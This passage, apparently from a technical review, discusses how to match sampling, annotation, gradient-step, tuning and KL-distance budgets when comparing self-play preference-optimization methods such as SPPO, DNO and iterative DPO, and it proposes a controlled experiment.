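- the number of responses that enter the loss;
- the number of gradient steps, with their batch size and learning rates;
- the number of settings developers try before choosing one;
- access to answers from a stronger model;
- the final KL distance from the starting model.

Few experiments can match the whole list, because several of these quantities depend on one another.

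### The cost of sampling and annotation

If a method samples K responses to each of n prompts, it needs

- nK generations;
- nK reward evaluations, if the annotator scores one response at a time;
- nK(K − 1)/2 comparisons, if the annotator compares every pair once.

Sampling five responses to each of 60,000 prompts takes 300,000 generations. A reward model would then make 300,000 evaluations, one per response. A preference model would make 600,000 comparisons, because the five responses to each prompt form ten pairs. If its output depends on which response comes first, comparing each pair in both orders doubles the total to 1.2 million. A person making one comparison a minute would need 10,000 hours to make 600,000 comparisons.

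The number of calls is a poor measure of computation. At K = 5, comparing every pair requires processing 20 responses per prompt, while scoring them separately requires processing five. But PairRM, the annotator for SPPO, has only 0.4 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its 600,000 comparisons would therefore take at most about a fifth of the computation of the reward model's 300,000 scores.

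Developers can also avoid comparing every pair. A knockout tournament finds the best and worst of eight responses in ten comparisons instead of 28, although the result can depend on the draw if the preferences are noisy or cyclic. In the DNO re-implementation, GPT-4o rated six responses in a single call, but Tsai and colleagues had to discard GPT-4o's whole reply when scores were missing. They also always listed GPT-4o's own response last, so any position bias would affect it systematically.

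### Why matching one quantity unmatches another

The table shows what happens when a developer matches prompts, generations or comparisons between a method that samples five responses per prompt and one that samples two. Both methods train on one pair per prompt.

| Method | Prompts | Generations | Comparisons | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples | 60,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 60,000 |
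| Two samples, same prompts | 60,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Two samples, same generations | 150,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Two samples, same comparisons | 600,000 | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |

The same number of training pairs can carry different amounts of information. If an annotator ranks K random responses perfectly, the best and worst are on average (K − 1)/(K + 1) of the quality distribution apart. That is one third for two samples and two thirds for five, so the five-sample method trains on pairs that differ more in quality.

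When a rule selects training pairs using the annotator's ratings, those ratings also affect how long training lasts. When Tsai and colleagues trained Mistral with DNO, the first round produced 63,978 new pairs and the third only 27,261, from equal shares of the prompts. With one pass through the data and 32 pairs per update, the new pairs give about 2,000 updates in the first round and 850 in the third, not counting pairs replayed from earlier rounds. Keeping the third round at 2,000 updates would have required more than two passes through its new pairs.

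The number of gradient steps doesn't measure how far a model moves, either. Wu and colleagues planned each SPPO round for 18 passes through the data and raised the learning rate over the first tenth of that schedule, but they carried forward the model from the end of the first pass. By then the learning rate had reached only about 56% of its peak, and it had averaged 28% of the peak over the pass. A schedule that rose and fell within a single pass would average 50%, so the same number of steps could move the model nearly twice as far.

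The number of passes also differed between SPPO and the iterative DPO run from He and colleagues that tied with it on LC win rate. SPPO made three passes, and the DPO run made eight in total.

Tuning trials count too, because picking the best of several settings inflates a score just as picking the best round does. If five settings are equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, picking the best gives an advantage of about 2.3 points on average over a baseline with one trial. Retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this advantage but not any real benefit of having searched more settings, so both methods still need the same number of trials.

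### What the published runs used

The table gives budgets for six training runs. Many counts were calculated from the published protocols. A dash means there is no comparable figure for running time.

| Run | Prompts and rounds | Responses generated | Annotation | Training data | Stronger model's answers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO (Wu and colleagues) | About 60,000 in 3 rounds | 300,000 | 600,000 comparisons | One pair per prompt | None | – |
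| SPPO (Wu and colleagues) | About 60,000 in 3 rounds | 300,000 | 600,000 comparisons | One pair per prompt | None | 66 minutes per round on eight H100s, in a later run |
| Practical DNO (Tsai and colleagues) | 63,967 in 3 rounds | 320,000 | 64,000 calls, each rating six responses | 1.3–3.0 new pairs per prompt for Mistral | 64,000 | 35–45 hours on four A100s |
| INPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 rounds | 8 per prompt | 8 scores, or 10–28 comparisons, per prompt | At most one pair per prompt | None | – |
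| MPO (Wang and colleagues) | 30,000 in 4 rounds | 90,000 | 60,000 comparisons | One response per prompt | None | – |
| Online DPO (Calandriello and colleagues) | Up to 30,000 steps | 2 per prompt | One comparison per prompt | One pair per prompt | None | – |

SPPO's loss could use all five responses to a prompt, but Wu and colleagues trained on one pair to keep the comparison with iterative DPO fair. They used the other three responses to help choose that pair and estimate its win rates. Chen and colleagues also trained on one pair in S-SPPO. One SPPO run estimated win rates from the chosen pair alone, but it still needed all five responses to choose the pair, so it didn't test sampling fewer responses.

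The DNO run needed two GPT-4o calls per prompt, one to write an answer and one for rating, or about 128,000 in total. Tsai and colleagues recorded about 126,000. Half the calls therefore produced answers from a stronger model. If iterative DPO doesn't also receive these answers, a comparison of the two methods measures the effect of the answers along with any other differences between the methods.

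MPO samples a third response, in addition to the two it compares, to estimate how well the model would normally do on that prompt, which makes the updates less noisy. The count of 60,000 comparisons assumes that the main response and this baseline response are each compared once with the opponent's response. MPO takes four gradient steps on each batch of 64 prompts, or about 1,900 in total. PPO, one of the methods MPO is compared with, trains a second network to predict rewards, so it uses more compute than its step count alone would indicate.

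Chen and colleagues timed one SPPO round with Llama 3 8B at about 49 minutes for generation and annotation and 16 minutes for training. They also mention 18 passes through the data, but 18 passes in 16 minutes would require nearly six updates a second, each on 64 pairs, so the 16 minutes probably cover one pass. Three rounds at this speed would use about 26 H100-hours.

A DNO round took three to four hours to generate responses, about two hours to rate them with parallel calls, and six to eight hours to train. Training took the largest share of the time for DNO, while generation and annotation took three quarters of the time for SPPO. Total time isn't a fair way to compare the algorithms, because hardware, software, response lengths and numbers of training pairs all differed.

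Nash-MD takes more computation to generate responses than plain self-play, because each token of its blended opponent's response requires probabilities from both the current policy and the reference policy. For responses of equal length, Nash-MD needs three model evaluations per token position (one for the policy's response and two for the blend's), compared with two for plain self-play and one for RLHF with a single response. Munos and colleagues trained Nash-MD and RLHF for the same number of steps, so Nash-MD used about three times as much computation for generation.

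A KL penalty also requires the reference model's probabilities, but the reference model can compute these for a finished response in a single pass, which is much faster than working token by token. MPO avoids the extra computation of a blend because its opponent is a single stored model.

### Matching the distance from the starting model

Two runs with identical counts can finish at different distances from the starting model. One can estimate this distance by sampling a response from the trained model for each of many prompts, summing log(π/π_ref) over the tokens of each response, and averaging the totals. π_ref has to be the original starting model, even if training updated the reference every round. If the totals have a standard deviation of 20, then 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 0.6.

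The comparisons of SPPO, DNO and MPO with their baselines do not include this measurement, so a higher win rate may come only from the policy moving further, as in the earlier three-response example.

Answer length affects comparisons between methods matched on KL distance. A model whose KL distance from its starting point averages 0.05 per token has a total distance of 20 for 400-token answers and 30 for 600-token answers. If two methods have the same total distance, the one with longer answers has changed less per token, so both figures are worth reporting.

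Developers can match distances by saving checkpoints during training and comparing two that have moved equally far from the starting model. This uses the same responses and annotations as the original runs, but the two checkpoints may differ in their number of gradient steps. Comparing only one pair can also hide a real advantage if one method can move further before its answers get worse. Plotting win rate against KL distance for all checkpoints would show whether one method does better at every distance or only moves further along the same curve.

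Best-of-n sampling provides a useful reference point on that curve. It draws n responses from the untrained model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores have no ties, its KL distance from the untrained model is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 1.8 for n = 16. By the ranking used to select it, the chosen response beats a new sample 16 times out of 17. A trained model that has moved much further than 1.8 and wins no more often by the same ranking has used its distance inefficiently.

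The formula is only approximate for the best-of-16 answers that Wu and colleagues selected with PairRM, because PairRM's average score for a response depends on the other samples. Best-of-16 needs no training but generates 15 extra responses for every answer. After 20,000 user prompts, it has generated 300,000 extra responses, as many as SPPO generates during training. For a widely used model, SPPO therefore soon requires fewer generations overall.

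### Offline, semi-online and online training

Methods with equal budgets can also differ in how old their training responses are. Offline training uses the same responses throughout, while fully online training samples new ones from the current model for every update. Semi-online training samples them from a copy of the model that is synced with the current one only after several updates.

Tsai and colleagues cite two studies that compare online and offline training. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that differences in the coverage or quality of the data did not fully explain why online training did better, and they identified sampling from the current policy as the deciding factor. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that semi-online training performed about as well as fully online training and much better than offline training.

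These findings weaken any argument for the equilibrium that relies on self-play beating offline DPO, because the gain could come entirely from fresh samples, which iterative DPO also uses. The findings also suggest that developers can save effort by generating responses in batches.

Semi-online training covers a wide range of refresh intervals. Online DPO refreshes its samples after every update, and MPO after every four. The runs by Wu and colleagues, with 20,000 prompts per round and a batch size of 64, made about 310 updates between refreshes, and the first DNO round for Mistral made about 2,000. Tsai and colleagues treat DNO's rounds as semi-online training, but they describe Lanchantin and colleagues' generator as catching up every few updates. A result at that interval is weak evidence about training for hundreds or thousands of updates on the same set of samples, because, as Tsai and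 colleagues note, the samples become less representative of the model as a round goes on.

Generating more responses doesn't necessarily produce more training data. In the DNO test that varied the number of samples per prompt, five samples gave 68,524 selected pairs and seven gave 68,819. The number of pairs that included GPT-4o's response fell from 35,145 with five samples to 23,205 with seven, although it should have risen. One possible reason is that GPT-4o more often returned incomplete ratings when it had eight responses to score.

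### A test that could separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would vary the loss and the annotator separately. A study by Ivison and colleagues (2024), which Tsai and colleagues cite, took a similar approach to DPO and PPO by separating the effects of the preference data, learning algorithm, reward model and prompts. For self-play, four combinations would be enough:

| | Preference model as annotator | Fixed reward model as annotator |
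|---|---|---|
| Squared loss (online IPO) | Seeks the equilibrium of a game that can contain cycles | Seeks the equilibrium of a game without cycles |
| DPO loss | Keeps refitting an implicit reward to new comparisons | Maximizes one fixed reward |

The reward model would be trained on the preference model's preferences between responses from pilot runs of both methods. The two annotators would then have the same source of information, but only the preference model could represent cyclic preferences. Some other differences would remain, because a Bradley-Terry model can fit preferences badly even when they contain no cycles.

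Every run would start from the same 8-billion-parameter model and use the same 60,000 prompts, with two random responses to each. Sampling only two responses makes the budgets easy to match. Each run would have 120,000 generations, 60,000 training pairs and about 940 updates at a batch size of 64. The preference model would judge each pair in both orders and the reward model would score each response once, so either model would be called 120,000 times. Random pairs also satisfy the condition that online IPO's theory requires.

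Both losses would use the annotator's probabilities instead of a definite winner, so DPO would also have a finite target. The starting model would be the reference throughout, and no run would use answers from a stronger model. Each run would sample new responses every 2,000 prompts, or about every 30 updates, to keep the samples recent without resampling for each update.

Each of the four combinations would get ten tuning trials, one for each pairing of five KL coefficients with two learning rates. The coefficients for DPO should be four times those for online IPO, following the approximation β = 4τ. The researchers would choose the best settings on separate prompts, then train each combination ten more times with different random seeds. They would compare the runs at a KL distance fixed in advance and at the end of training.

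The final judge should come from a different model family than the annotator and the starting model. A second judge from another family would check whether the result depends on the first. People could also compare about 1,000 pairs of answers, for a standard error of 1.6 points. The researchers should repeat the analysis using only answers of similar length, and run benchmarks with fixed solutions, such as GSM8K, to check whether the model has lost abilities.

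Test prompts should not appear in the training data. Tsai and colleagues found 13 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions word for word in their processed UltraFeedback data, but did not search for near-duplicates. The overlap is small and easy to remove before training.

The smallest effect this design could detect depends mainly on the variation between runs. The online IPO and DPO experiment by Calandriello and colleagues gives a rough estimate of that variation, a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If the variation were the same here, ten pairs of runs would detect a true lead of about 3.8 points with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. With five pairs, the lead would have to be more than 6 points. Averaging the effect of the loss over both annotators, or the effect of the annotator over both losses, would use 20 pairs and lower the detectable lead to about 2.5 points.

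The cost is manageable. By Chen and colleagues' timings, a run that generates two responses instead of five would take about 14 H100-hours. The 40 tuning runs and 40 final runs would take about 1,100 H100-hours, plus the extra compute for an annotator larger than PairRM. Comparing neighbouring cells of the table in both orders would take 160,000 calls to each judge, or about $2,000 at AlpacaEval's 2024 price per comparison.

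If preference cycles are responsible for the gains, runs with the preference model should beat runs with the reward model, whichever loss they use. The advantage should be largest on prompts where repeated comparisons reveal a cycle, which would help rule out the explanation that the reward model is just less accurate. If the squared loss has a similar advantage with both models, the cause is more likely to be its bounded targets or the way it trains.

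This experiment would clearly show a lead of several points. But in the theoretical examples, which cover Bradley-Terry preferences and preference cycles with a KL penalty, the equilibrium's advantage over RLHF is mostly smaller than 1 point. Detecting a 1-point lead would take about 115 pairs of runs for each comparison. Effects that small are easier to study in games with few enough responses to solve exactly.
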